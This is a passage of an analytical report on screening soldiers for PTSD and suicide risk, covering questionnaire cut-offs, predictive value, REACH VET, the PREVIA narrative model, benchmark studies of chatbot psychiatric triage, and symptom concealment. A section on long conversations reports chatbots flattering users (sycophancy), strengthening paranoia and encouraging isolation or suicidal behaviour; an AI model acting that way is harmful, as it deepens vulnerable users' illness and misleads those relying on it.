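| 2 | 1,506 | 306 | 1,200 | 14 | 20% |
| 3 | 1,027 | 287 | 740 | 33 | 28% |
| 4 | 563 | 249 | 314 | 71 | 44% |
| 5 | 232 | 165 | 67 | 155 | 71% |

Lowering the cut-off from five to four adds about three false alarms for each extra case found. Lowering it from four to three adds about 11, and from three to two about 24. If a missed case is considered 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the right cut-off is three. If it is considered five times as bad, the right cut-off is four. In the veterans study, three came out best on a statistic that penalises only missed cases, as long as specificity stayed at about 80%, and four came out best on a statistic that weighs both errors equally. An army that adopts the usual cut-off of three is therefore also accepting a judgement about which error is worse.

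The harm from a false alarm depends on what happens to the soldier after the flag. A false alarm that leads to a friendly conversation does little harm, while one that leads to evacuation or the loss of a deployment does a lot. In *The diagnostic accuracy of the posttraumatic stress disorder checklist (PCL-C)*, a study of the Australian Defence Force, Searle, Van Hooff and colleagues name stigma and career harm among the possible results of a soldier's score. A tool that can trigger several responses therefore needs several thresholds, with the lowest for the mildest response. A soldier who states a suicide plan should go to a clinician whatever the score.

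C(miss) should include only the harm that a flag would have averted. If the clinic can help one in four of the soldiers it sees, a ratio of 20 to 1 falls to 5 to 1, and the threshold rises from 4.8% to about 17%. Screening is therefore less useful where treatment is weak or unavailable, even if the tool is very accurate.

The formula also needs calibrated risks: among soldiers to whom a model assigns a 5% risk, about 5 in 100 should turn out to be cases. A model can rank soldiers perfectly and still be miscalibrated. If it doubles everyone's risk, a soldier whose true risk is 3% appears at 6% and crosses the 4.8% threshold. Large calibration errors are easy to make. Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) point out in *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* that many studies use samples in which half the people are cases. Without correction, a model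 trained on such a sample would assign a 50% risk to a soldier whose features are equally common among cases and non-cases. In the brigade with 20 suicide attempts a year, that soldier's true risk is 0.5%. Questionnaire totals are not probabilities, so converting them into risks requires local data.

Clinic hours can override the calculation. At 45 minutes each, assessing the 1,027 soldiers flagged at a cut-off of three would take one officer about 19 weeks, by which time many of the answers would be out of date. The brigade's two licensed officers could assess 107 soldiers in a month if each could spare ten hours a week, but even a cut-off of five flags more than twice that number. The brigade would then be basing its threshold on staffing, and it should not present this as a medical judgement. It could instead count the soldiers whose risk justifies an assessment but whom the clinic has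 no time to see, and use that count to argue for more clinicians.

A second test can reduce the assessment workload. If the 824 soldiers flagged in the first example took another, equally accurate test, 314 would screen positive again, and 74% of them would have PTSD. This would save about 380 hours of assessment, but the number of missed cases would rise from 48 to 89. The calculation also assumes that the two tests make unrelated errors, which is optimistic because a soldier who screens positive from lack of sleep will probably do so on both tests.

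### Why a cut-off fails in another population

Of the 396 veterans, 17% had PTSD, and at a cut-off of three, 48% of positive results were correct. With the same questionnaire and cut-off, 28% of positive results are correct in the brigade, where 8% have PTSD, and 8% would be correct in a unit where 2% have it.

Sensitivity and specificity also vary between groups. *Brief Mental Health Disorder Screening Questionnaires and Use with Public Safety Personnel*, a review, reports values of 0.95 and 0.85 for the same cut-off in another sample of veterans, and 0.91 and 0.78 in a Korean sample. In the brigade, the PC-PTSD-5 would flag 856 soldiers with these veteran values and 1,101 with the Korean values. The additional 245 soldiers would take up more than four weeks of an officer's time. Some of the variation may come from study methods, since the two veteran studies checked the questionnaire against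 different diagnostic interviews. Language, culture and the other illnesses in a population could also contribute.

The best cut-off also depends on who is in the study. Murphy, Ross and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring optimum cut-off scores to screen for probable posttraumatic stress disorder*, tested two other PTSD questionnaires, including the PCL-5, on British veterans seeking treatment. The best cut-offs were higher than the recommended ones, likely because nearly everyone who seeks treatment is distressed, so even those without PTSD score high. An army that used these cut-offs for routine screening could miss soldiers with milder PTSD.

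Most of the figures in this section come from veterans, who differ from serving soldiers in that they no longer risk losing a deployment and may answer more freely. Searle and colleagues note that several armed forces routinely used an older PTSD checklist although nobody knew whether its established cut-off of 50 was the best one for military personnel.

AI models have the same weakness. *Genetic and Social Determinants of Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*, a 2026 review, warns that prediction models can perform worse when the prevalence of PTSD, the mix of injuries or the timing of measurements changes. It recommends recalibrating them locally and comparing them with a simple model based on trauma severity, current symptoms, psychiatric history and social circumstances. This is good advice, but a single brigade would struggle to follow it. To estimate how many cases a tool misses, clinicians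 have to interview soldiers it did not flag. In the first example, interviewing 200 of them would find about three cases, too few for a reliable estimate. Armies would have to pool results from many units, which brings back the problem of differences between units.

### Predicting suicide from records

Supporters of risk models point out that suicide risk is highly concentrated. The best-known military example comes from Army STARRS, a large research programme on suicide among US soldiers. Kessler and colleagues reported in 2015 that the 5% of soldiers' psychiatric hospital stays with the highest predicted risk accounted for about 53% of the suicides in the year after discharge. Spittal and colleagues cite a similar result for civilians who had seen mental health specialists, where the top 5% accounted for 48% of suicides within 90 days. If a clinic can follow only a few people closely, a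 model like this selects them much better than random choice would.

REACH VET, the US veterans' programme, uses a far stricter cut-off. Each month its model estimates every patient's risk of suicide over the next 30 days, and the programme flags the 0.1% at highest risk. According to *Retraining the veterans health administration's REACH VET suicide risk prediction model*, this was about 6,800 patients a month in 2021. Clinicians then contact each veteran and review the treatment plan.

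The model flags very few of the veterans who die by suicide. *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction* reports a positive predictive value for suicide death of 0.05% and a false negative rate of 98.1%. In 2021, 2,429 Department of Veterans Affairs patients died by suicide, about 200 a month. If the 0.05% refers to the 30-day window, three or four of those 200 would have been among the 6,800 on that month's list. The strict cut-off does not fully explain this, because the list had room for all 200.

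Even so, the flagged group is at high risk. It makes up 0.1% of patients but accounts for 1.9% of the deaths, 19 times its share. Early validation studies cited in *Addressing Suicide in the Veteran Population* found suicide rates 30 to 60 times higher among flagged veterans. The difference may arise because the studies covered different periods or patients. Outreach may also have prevented some deaths among flagged patients, which would make the model look worse than it is.

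With a predictive value of 0.05%, the programme contacts 2,000 veterans for each one who goes on to die by suicide. By the cost formula, this is worthwhile if preventing a death justifies 2,000 unnecessary contacts and the contact does prevent it. Many people would accept the first condition, given how little a phone call and a review of treatment cost, but the second is in doubt. *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) studied 173,313 people before and after the programme began. It found fewer non-fatal suicide attempts but no association with suicide deaths, according to the summary in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk* (Dent, Cooper and McCarthy, 2025). The analysis of deaths covered only six months, and so few people die by suicide in that time, even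 in a high-risk group, that the study could have missed a modest benefit.

The model also performs differently in different groups. Veterans involved with the criminal legal system have an annual suicide rate of about 150 per 100,000, compared with about 40 for other patients. The model's predictive value for these veterans was 0.10%, twice that for other patients, and it missed 82.4% of their deaths, compared with 98.1% among other patients. The model is also known to be weaker for women. The Fuller Project, a news organisation, reported in 2024 that the original model gave weight to being male and left out military sexual trauma. The department's revised version, REACH VET 2.0, includes it.

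The broader research on suicide prediction gives little reason to expect a much better model soon. Belsher and colleagues concluded in 2019 that most models had a predictive value of 1% or less for suicide death. In 2025, Spittal and colleagues pooled 53 machine learning studies with 35 million records and reached a similar conclusion. In studies that followed people over time, models for suicide had a sensitivity of 45% and a specificity of 95%, almost the same as the hypothetical brigade tool. Their combined predictive value was 6%, assuming that 0.7% of people die by suicide in a year, which is far above the rate in the general population.

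Study design explains some of the more impressive results in this field. For self-harm, models had a sensitivity of 82% in studies that compared selected cases with selected controls, but only 46% in studies that followed whole groups. Spittal and colleagues judged just three of the 53 studies to be at low risk of bias.

None of the 53 studies followed serving soldiers, but three covered US veterans. A model for Gulf War veterans had a predictive value of 60% for self-harm, though it found only 27% of cases. Two models for suicide among veterans who had been psychiatric inpatients had predictive values of 1.2% and 1.6%.

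Spittal and colleagues conclude that these models are too inaccurate either for screening or for deciding who gets treatment. They recommend that everyone who comes to hospital after self-harm should receive a needs assessment, treatment for risk factors that can change, and proven aftercare. This is convincing for a small high-risk group, because a clinic can see every member without ranking them. It is harder to apply to a brigade of 4,000 with two licensed officers, who have to decide whom to see first. Their conclusion is also most persuasive for expensive treatments such as a hospital stay, which would go mostly to the wrong people. A list of soldiers to call could still be useful, provided nobody assumes that soldiers left off it are safe.

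### PREVIA: predicting PTSD from a three-minute story

PREVIA, which researchers at NYU Langone Health in New York presented in November 2026, is meant to predict PTSD from a patient's own account of a recent event rather than from records. Within 24 hours of the event, injured patients at two trauma centres had three minutes on video to respond to the request "Tell me about the event that brought you to the ED." One month later, the researchers assessed them for PTSD with a standard clinical interview.

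Two language models independently check a transcript of the answer for early stress symptoms, reactions during the event, risk factors and protective factors. Another model reconciles their findings, and the system produces a risk score from 0 to 100 with an explanation. The system uses openly available models without further training, so other hospitals can test it without access to the patients' data.

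Because this design predicts a later disorder, it suits the first day after a firefight better than a PTSD questionnaire does. Kiến Thức's *AI có thể nhận diện nguy cơ sang chấn tâm lý*, a Vietnamese news report, gives a sensitivity of 95.4% among all 145 patients. The area under the curve was 78.5%, which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who developed PTSD scored higher than a randomly chosen patient who did not.

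The most widely reported result comes from a smaller comparison between PREVIA and an emergency doctor with more than 24 years of experience. PREVIA's sensitivity was 100% and the doctor's was 88.9%. HealthDay (2026) describes the 30 people in this comparison as patients diagnosed with PTSD, which cannot be right because 88.9% of 30 is not a whole number. Kiến Thức describes them only as 30 cases and gives areas under the curve of 84.39% for PREVIA and 83.86% for the doctor. All of these figures fit a group of nine patients with PTSD and 21 without it. In such a group, PREVIA would have found all nine patients with PTSD and the doctor eight, a difference of one patient.

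Detecting nine out of nine cases is much weaker evidence of high sensitivity than detecting 30 out of 30. If all 30 had been cases, the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity would start at about 88%. With nine, it starts at about 66%, so a system that misses a third of cases could still have detected all nine.

Kiến Thức also reports a positive predictive value of about 50%. With nine true cases, this means about nine false alarms among the 21 patients without PTSD, a false alarm rate of 43%. The sample is so small that the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 22% to 66%.

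Suppose a unit used PREVIA on 200 soldiers after an attack, and 8% of them, or 16, would go on to develop PTSD. Even if it flagged all 16, it would also flag about 79 of the other 184. Nearly half the unit would screen positive, and only 17% of those flagged would develop PTSD. The predictive value was 50% in New York partly because 30% of the patients in the comparison had PTSD. The system might be more useful for identifying the 105 soldiers who need less follow-up, but only if its true sensitivity is close to 100%. At 66%, it would miss five or six of the 16.

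Other research gives reason for caution about predicting PTSD from stories. *Can machine learning predict PTSD symptoms from trauma narratives of children* found that two language models trained on children's accounts of trauma predicted symptom severity worse than guessing the average for every child. Those models were older and smaller, and children may describe trauma differently from adults. Soldiers may also describe it differently, especially if they expect a commander to hear about the recording.

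The PREVIA researchers want to screen patients in the emergency department because few are still in touch with the hospital a month later. Armies mostly do not have this problem, since a soldier is usually still with his unit by then and a medic can give him the PC-PTSD-5. An army considering PREVIA should therefore compare it with this later screening, as well as with a doctor's judgement on the first day.

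## How language models misjudge psychiatric urgency

A questionnaire score can show a clinic whom to assess, but not whether a soldier can safely wait. Conversational tools have to judge that from what someone types or says. Two studies from early 2026 tested how well language models judge urgency. The first, on psychiatric cases, found that chatbots mostly overestimate it. The second, mainly on general medicine, became known for the finding that a chatbot missed half of all emergencies. Neither study tested a military tool, but Molhim and Train the Trainers use the same kind of model.

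### Fifteen chatbots and 112 psychiatric cases

*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) tested chatbots from eight companies on 112 fictional cases between 25 and 29 March 2026. The cases covered 28 pairings of a psychiatric condition, such as depression, psychosis or drug intoxication, with a danger, such as suicide, violence or self-neglect. For each pairing, a language model wrote one case at each of four levels of urgency: routine care, assessment within a week, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, and immediate emergency care. A psychiatrist checked all the cases.

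Another model turned each case into a message from the patient, or from a friend or relative if the patient was unlikely to write. The messages were typically about 560 words long and contained every fact needed to judge the urgency. The chatbot, which could not ask questions, then chose an urgency level, gave its reasons and rated its confidence.

The chatbots under-triaged 23 of 415 emergencies (5.5%), recommending assessment within 24 to 48 hours in all 23. The 95% confidence interval is wide, from 1.8% to 15.9%, because the same cases and chatbots recur throughout the data. Qwen3 missed eight of its 28 emergencies and Llama 4 Maverick missed six, together accounting for 14 of the 23 misses, while seven chatbots missed none. This is a concern for offline military tools because Train the Trainers uses smaller models from the Qwen and Llama families.

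The other 763 of the 786 wrong answers (97.1%) overstated the urgency. The chatbots were least accurate on the intermediate cases, which needed an assessment within a week. They got 19.6% of these right, less than the 25% expected from random guessing, and four chatbots got all 28 wrong.

If a tool with these error rates assessed 1,000 distressed soldiers, of whom 10 were emergencies, 90 urgent, 200 intermediate and 700 routine, it would rate about 580 of them too urgently. It would correctly rate about nine of the ten emergencies, but it would also rate about 43 of the urgent cases as emergencies, so fewer than one in five of its emergency ratings would be correct. In a forward unit, each emergency rating could lead to a request for a scarce flight.

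Much of the error comes from where the chatbots set the thresholds between urgency levels. They ranked the cases by urgency fairly well and differed mainly in these thresholds. Those that missed fewer emergencies also over-triaged more. When Weilnhammer and colleagues converted each chatbot's answers with a fixed rule (for example, reading one chatbot's "urgent" as "intermediate"), average accuracy rose from 51% to 68%, and no chatbot missed more emergencies. They tested the rule on new wordings of the same cases, so the gain could be smaller on new cases.

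The missed emergencies are harder to fix because they follow a pattern. All 23 misses occurred in nine cases. The worst was a person with severe panic disorder who had eaten too little for five days, had barely slept and could not stay safe without supervision. Seven of the 15 chatbots rated this person as able to wait a day or two. In 20 of the 23 misses, the chatbot's written reasons described a severe decline, a loss of self-protection or some other serious harm, and often justified the lower rating by the absence of suicidal intent, violence or another textbook sign. In one case, a depressed single parent had stopped looking after three young children, and Qwen3 gave more weight to the parent's lack of intent to self-harm than to the danger to the children.

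A soldier can be in mortal danger without wanting to die. Loss of function defines a combat stress reaction, and someone who no longer takes cover or drinks water may never mention suicide. A model that looks mainly for suicidal statements would do poorly on these cases. Even explicit danger did not always lead to a sufficiently urgent rating. Llama 4 Maverick assigned a timeframe of 24 to 48 hours to someone who had tried to break into a neighbour's home with a hunting knife while hearing voices that gave commands.

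The chatbots reported "high" confidence for all 23 misses and for 95.6% of all ratings, so a supervisor who reviewed only the low-confidence cases would have seen none of the missed emergencies.

Clinicians' judgement is the natural standard for comparison, but it is not very consistent. Weilnhammer and colleagues had 50 clinicians rate the same cases. Two clinicians chose the same level for a case 63.1% of the time, and a clinician and a chatbot did so 58.2% of the time. The clinicians disagreed most about the two middle levels. At least three-quarters of them agreed on a level for 11 of the cases written as intermediate, and for five of those 11 they chose "urgent". Some of the apparent over-triage therefore reflects the researchers' labels. However, the chatbots still under-triaged 8.1% of the cases that at least three-quarters of the clinicians called emergencies.

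The clinicians' judgments are also an imperfect standard for comparison. They spent under two minutes on each case, and only one of the 50 clinicians is recorded as a psychiatrist, although the specialty of 38 is unknown or unspecific.

### ChatGPT Health and the 52% figure

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) began a three-day test of it, which they reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios, each in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added laboratory values and examination findings. They ran these 60 vignettes under 16 conditions, producing 960 responses. The conditions varied the patient's race and gender, whether friends or family played down the symptoms, and whether the patient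 had trouble getting to care.

ChatGPT Health was widely reported to have under-triaged 52% of emergencies. That figure is 33 of 64 responses to two scenarios, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). The asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. On 27 January the researchers added four textbook emergencies, including stroke and severe allergic reaction, and ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right.

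Only three of the 30 scenarios were psychiatric: passive suicidal thoughts in worsening depression, suicidal thoughts with a method in mind, and a first episode of psychosis. The passive suicidal thoughts and psychosis scenarios each had a single correct answer, and ChatGPT Health rated their urgency too low in one of 64 responses and too high in 11. For the patient with a method in mind, Ramaswamy and colleagues accepted either an emergency department visit or a doctor's appointment within 24 to 48 hours. Since none of the three scenarios had emergency care as its only correct answer, the 52% figure doesn't measure how often ChatGPT Health misses a psychiatric emergency.

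In borderline cases, where two neighbouring urgency levels were both acceptable, reassurance from friends or family that minimised the symptoms made responses more likely to depart from the case's baseline answer. The share that did so rose from 3.3% to 13.3%, a roughly 4.5-fold increase in the raw odds. The published odds ratio of 11.7 (confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases. Only 21 of the 40 departures were towards less urgent care, and the reassurance had no clear effect in cases with one right answer. If a sergeant insists that one of his soldiers is fine, a tool like this might change its advice in a borderline case, but not reliably towards less urgent care.

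The part of the study most relevant to psychiatry is a later test of crisis messages. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show a banner with a suicide hotline number when a user seems at risk. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested seven scenarios with suicidal thoughts, each in two versions, and the banner appeared for only four of the 14 vignettes. For a patient who had a suicide method in mind, it appeared in all 16 responses when the vignette had no laboratory results and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones, though blood tests don't measure suicidal intent.

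*Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), a press release from Mount Sinai, the researchers' own institution, quotes the senior author describing the alerts as "inverted relative to clinical risk". The counts do not support this well. Alerts appeared in 16 of 96 responses (17%) when the patient had a method in mind and in 25 of 128 (20%) when the patient did not, and a single scenario produced 23 of those 25. The alerts were unpredictable, which is a fault in a safety feature even if they were not inverted.

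In the reviews that Nature Medicine published with the paper, one reviewer doubted that tidy vignettes by clinicians resemble what people type, and thought that people in an emergency would call an ambulance rather than consult a chatbot. A soldier at an isolated outpost may not have that choice. Another reviewer objected to forcing the chatbot to pick one letter from A to D, and to a main claim that depended on two conditions. The same reviewer noted that race, gender and the other variations barely changed the answers, so the 960 responses amounted to fewer than 960 separate tests. In response, Ramaswamy and colleagues added the textbook emergencies and more suicidal scenarios, and described the study as a stress test. They also argued that real users would probably get worse advice, since they give less complete information.

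OpenAI made a similar objection to the format. Its spokesperson told Medical Economics that ChatGPT Health is built for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions, not for judging a case from one prompt. The company has also said the product "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", according to Healthcare Brew (2026). These are fair points about the 52% figure, but neither is evidence that ChatGPT Health does better in a real conversation.

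### Why the two studies disagree

The two studies used similar four-level scales and found almost opposite patterns:

| Level | Timing in the psychiatric study | Correct | Timing in the ChatGPT Health study | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Self-care or routine appointment | 46.2% | Monitor at home | 35.2% |
| B | Within a week | 19.6% | Within the next few weeks | 93.0% |
| C | Within 24–48 hours | 52.4% | Within 24–48 hours | 76.9% |
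| D | Immediately | 94.4% | Emergency department now | 48.4% |

The ChatGPT Health figures cover only the cases with a single correct answer.

Part of the contrast comes from the cases. The psychiatric study had 28 emergencies, many with obvious danger signs, while the ChatGPT Health study had two, and judging those depended on how an illness was likely to progress. The scales also differ more than they seem to. A cautious chatbot can easily move from "within a week" to "within 48 hours", but the step from "within the next few weeks" is much larger. Weilnhammer and colleagues also tested the underlying models directly, whereas ChatGPT Health is a finished product with its own hidden instructions.

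The answer format also affects measured triage errors. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the 60 original vignettes through six newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. On the same four emergency vignettes, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% of the time when they received the same facts as an ordinary patient's message and answered in their own words. All the free-text answers scored as under-triage advised care the same day, which the scoring counted as 24 to 48 hours. The format had the opposite effect in an earlier experiment with a different asthma case. Three models rarely or never chose the letter for emergency care, but recommended emergency care in all 25 attempts when they could answer freely.

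The evidence weakens the arguments of both OpenAI and its critics. A more natural format does not reliably improve the models' results, and a single error rate means little without the exact prompt and scoring rule. An army testing a triage tool should therefore use the screens and answer options its medics will use.

The study by Fraile Navarro and colleagues is the closest thing to a retest so far, but it could not include ChatGPT Health, which was not available in their region. Mount Sinai has announced plans to test updated versions. Newer models have since appeared and may do better, but Weilnhammer and colleagues found no steady improvement between generations. In four model families, the share of emergencies caught changed by between −3.6 and +7.1 percentage points from the older model to the newer one.

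### What a single message leaves out

Both main studies gave the model all the facts at once. In practice, someone has to draw them out. A soldier might type, "Not sleeping great, bit fed up, the lads are winding me up," and not mention that he thinks his section is plotting against him and that he sleeps with a loaded pistol. A benchmark message would include both facts. Given only what he typed, even a model that triages perfectly would have no reason to call anyone unless it asked the right question.

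In an Oxford study, researchers gave members of the public medical scenarios and had them consult chatbots. Only 43% then chose the right next step, such as going to the emergency room or staying home, according to Riddle (2026) in *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn*. Two participants described the same life-threatening condition. The chatbot sent the one who wrote of "the worst headache I've ever had" to the emergency room, but suggested aspirin and staying home to the other, who didn't use that phrase. OpenAI says the study used an older version of ChatGPT and that it has since fixed some of the problems.

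Follow-up questions could narrow this gap, and models seem inclined to ask for more information. Of the free-text answers that Fraile Navarro and colleagues collected for the emergency vignettes, 60% made the urgency depend on something the patient still had to check or report. Neither study tested whether a model asks the questions that matter or changes its advice in response to the answers.

Irrelevant wording can also change a model's advice. In *Sense and Sensitivity*, Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rewrote general medical cases to make the patient's language more colourful or hesitant, or to change or remove the patient's gender. They compared five models with practising physicians. On the original cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. Colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10 percentage points and that of Qwen2.5-32B, a smaller model,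 by 16.

A rewrite might accidentally change the medical facts, so Gourabathina and colleagues also looked separately at cases where most physicians gave the same recommendation before and after the rewrite. In these cases, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by an average of 3.6 points across all the rewrites and Qwen2.5-32B's fell by 13, while the physicians' accuracy hardly changed. All five models are fairly old, but two belong to the Llama and Qwen families.

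Nobody seems to have tested how the differences between soldiers' language and these rewrites affect the advice. Military slang can make distress sound like a joke. Understatement is closer to the opposite of colourful language, so the results do not show whether it would make the advice more or less urgent. Weilnhammer and colleagues found that accuracy barely changed when a second language model rewrote their messages, but two language models probably write more like each other than like an exhausted soldier. Dialect adds a further risk for spoken tools such as Molhim, because the software first has to transcribe the soldier's words. If it drops the "not" from "I'm not safe", the triage model receives a message saying that the soldier is safe.

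### Long conversations and delusions

In a long conversation, a chatbot's replies can also affect how ill the person becomes. EIN Presswire's *Knowing when to seek real help*, a June 2026 Army article, quotes Colonel Amit Gupta, a psychiatrist who heads mental health at the Army hospital at Fort Hood, Texas. He says there have already been cases of chatbots "strengthening people's paranoia or encouraging isolation and aggressive or suicidal behavior". Gupta does not give the number of cases, name the chatbots or say whether the patients were soldiers. His account shows that military psychiatrists are worried about the problem, but it does not show how common the problem is. Medical Economics cites an estimate that 560,000 users a week show possible signs of psychosis or mania, but the estimate does not show that a chatbot caused or worsened any of these signs.

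Gupta's explanation is that chatbots usually try to please the user, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. In *TRUSTMH-BENCH* (March 2026), Xiong, Wang and colleagues tested 12 models, half of them specialised for mental health. They found significant weaknesses in the general-purpose models' resistance to sycophancy, and no model did well on every aspect of trustworthiness they measured.

Paranoia is especially hard to handle in a war zone because suspicion is often reasonable there. If a soldier writes that the unit's interpreter is passing information to the enemy, he could be right, mistaken or psychotic. A chatbot that helps him list the evidence may strengthen a delusion over several nights, even though each reply looks sensible on its own. A comrade, unlike the chatbot, knows the interpreter and can see that the soldier has stopped sleeping. A test that ends after the chatbot's first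 reply cannot detect this gradual harm.

Gupta says the technology can offer immediate support and encourage people to seek care, and he expects its use to grow because there are too few therapists. The risk is lower for a tool that asks a fixed set of questions and then stops than for one that invites a soldier to keep talking.

### Does agreement between models make them safer?

Train the Trainers relies partly on agreement between its models, which is sound if the models err independently. Suppose each of three models is wrong 10% of the time and the majority decides. The majority is wrong when exactly two models are wrong or when all three are:

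3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

If three models each misjudge 10% of cases and their errors are independent, a majority vote lowers the error rate to 2.8%. If the models always fail on the same cases, the majority is still wrong 10% of the time, and the second and third models add only false reassurance. If half of each model's errors are shared by all three and the rest are independent, the rate is about 5.8%.

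Language models are unlikely to make these errors independently of one another, because they learn from much of the same text, in which suicidal intent and violence are the standard signs of a psychiatric emergency. The recurring reasons in the 23 missed emergencies fit this explanation, although Weilnhammer and colleagues did not test what caused the pattern.

The study's list of misses shows that Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3 often missed the same emergencies. Llama missed six of the 28 and Qwen3 missed eight, and five of these were the same cases. If their errors were independent, they would have about 1.7 misses in common, and an overlap of at least five would happen about three times in 1,000. The Mistral model missed none, but it also rated all 28 intermediate cases too urgently. A majority vote of the three would have missed the five emergencies that both Llama and Qwen3 missed, or 18%.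 The prototype in Train the Trainers uses different versions of models from these three families, and its reconciling model can overrule a majority, so its error rate could be higher or lower.

Voting still helps somewhat. Across all possible trios of the 15 chatbots, a majority vote would have missed about 2.9% of emergencies on average, compared with 5.5% for a single chatbot. If the chatbots' errors were independent, the trios would have missed less than 1%. A vote of all 15 would have caught every emergency, but it would have caught the panic disorder case by only eight votes to seven.

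Asking one model several times is much less useful than asking several different models. When Weilnhammer and colleagues gave each chatbot the same message three times, the three answers were identical in 91% of cases, and a majority vote raised the share of emergencies caught from 94.3% to only 94.9%. Consistency may even be a bad sign. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (Mancoridis and Hitzig, 2026) found that models which agreed more with their own earlier output also reproduced more of the clinical errors that physicians had identified. This is a correlation across ten models, each checking its own work, so it does not directly apply to a panel of different models.

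Acting on the most urgent of the three answers would be safer for emergencies. An average trio of chatbots would then miss only about 0.4% of the emergencies in this test, but over-triage would increase. A single chatbot already classified 48% of the urgent cases as emergencies, and with three the share could reach 86% if their errors were independent.

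## Concealed symptoms and confidentiality

The error rates in the previous sections come mostly from invented cases or from people with little reason to lie. Even an accurate questionnaire or a well-designed chatbot can miss the symptoms of a soldier who falsely says he sleeps well because he fears the consequences of telling the truth.

### Why soldiers hide or exaggerate symptoms

If a soldier has nightmares after a deployment and reports them on the official form, they enter his medical record, and he may expect to lose a security clearance, a posting or a promotion. If he admits to suicidal thoughts, someone may take away his rifle, and in an infantry platoon everyone will notice. Fox News quotes Lieutenant Colonel Christopher Warner, an Army researcher, on soldiers' worries about their careers and "how others will perceive them". In Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing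 MH Problems*, the psychiatrist Elspeth Ritchie complains that too many mental health waiting rooms are separate from other waiting areas, so anyone who sees a soldier there can tell why he came.

Soldiers with more symptoms to report also seem to worry more about stigma. *Stigma, Barriers to Care, and Use of Mental Health Services*, a study of US soldiers after combat, cites earlier findings that soldiers who screened positive for a mental health problem were about twice as likely as others to have this concern. Only half of the soldiers with a mental health problem said they had sought care within a year.

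Some soldiers do not report diagnoses that the military already has on record. Nevin (2009), in *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis*, studied 15,195 US service members who deployed to Afghanistan in 2007 and found that the mandatory questionnaire before deployment did a poor job of identifying those with a recent mental health diagnosis. A few may have forgotten the diagnosis or thought it no longer counted, but a clinician with access to their records could have seen it without asking them.

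Other soldiers have reasons to exaggerate. A conscript may want to go home, and a soldier with a bad back may think a PTSD diagnosis will help him get a disability pension. The same sergeant could deny his nightmares when he is up for promotion and emphasize them when he retires. In the hypothetical brigade of 4,000, suppose that 5% of the 3,128 healthy soldiers whom the tool would have cleared claim enough symptoms to screen positive. False alarms would rise from 552 to about 708. A test for faking would remove some of these, but if it misclassified one in ten honest soldiers as faking, about 27 of the 272 correctly flagged soldiers would be among them.

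### How much soldiers hold back

Warner and colleagues published the best-known measurement of concealment in 2011. In their study, 3,502 soldiers from one US infantry brigade completed the routine post-deployment screening in 2008, and their answers went on their records. The researchers invited 2,500 of them to answer many of the same questions anonymously, and 1,712 did. Rates of depression, PTSD, suicidal thoughts and interest in care were two to four times higher on the anonymous survey.

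The study could not match each soldier's two sets of answers. As *Reporting Mental Health Symptoms* (Lucas, Rizzo and colleagues, 2017) notes, it compared the volunteers' average with that of the larger group that took the official screen. Soldiers with problems may have been more likely to volunteer, which would exaggerate the gap, but this is unlikely to explain all of it. If the invited soldiers were typical of the brigade, their rates would still have been about 1.4 to 2.7 times the official ones even if none of the 788 who declined had a problem.

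Only 20.3% of the soldiers who screened positive for depression or PTSD said they were uncomfortable answering honestly on the official form. A doubling of the rate under anonymity implies that the official form missed half the cases, so many soldiers must have withheld symptoms without reporting discomfort. They may have played down their symptoms out of habit or hurried through the form to get home. In the British armed forces, anonymity increased reports of PTSD but not of more common disorders such as anxiety and depression.

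If concealment halves the tool's sensitivity in the hypothetical brigade and leaves its specificity unchanged, the tool finds 136 of the 320 soldiers with PTSD and misses 184. Halving is the mild end of Warner's range, and a fourfold gap would correspond to a quarter of the original sensitivity:

| Sensitivity | Cases found | Cases missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Chance of PTSD after a negative result |
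|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 (honest answers) | 272 | 48 | 552 | 33% | 1.5% |
| 0.425 (half) | 136 | 184 | 552 | 20% | 5.6% |
| 0.2125 (a quarter) | 68 | 252 | 552 | 11% | 7.5% |

In the last row, a negative result gives a clinician almost no information, since it only lowers the chance of PTSD from 8% to 7.5%. Lowering the cut-off helps detect soldiers who slightly understate their symptoms, but a soldier who answers no to every question scores zero and screens negative at any cut-off.

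The clinic might not notice the problem. Healthy soldiers also play down poor sleep and irritability, and if this halved the false alarms too, 33% of positive results would still be correct. Clinicians who assessed only the flagged soldiers would find the expected share of correct results and would not see the 184 missed cases.

### Will soldiers tell a machine more?

Supporters of conversational screeners often argue that soldiers will confide in a machine what they would hide from a person. The argument has four steps:

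1. Soldiers hold back because they fear what a listener will think or do.
2. A machine does not judge them, and nobody else is in the room.
3. Soldiers therefore tell a machine more.
4. What they tell it leads to care that they would otherwise have gone without.

Soldiers may conceal symptoms out of embarrassment or fear of the consequences. Answering a machine can spare a soldier the embarrassment of describing his nightmares to a doctor, but it does not change what the army does with his answers.

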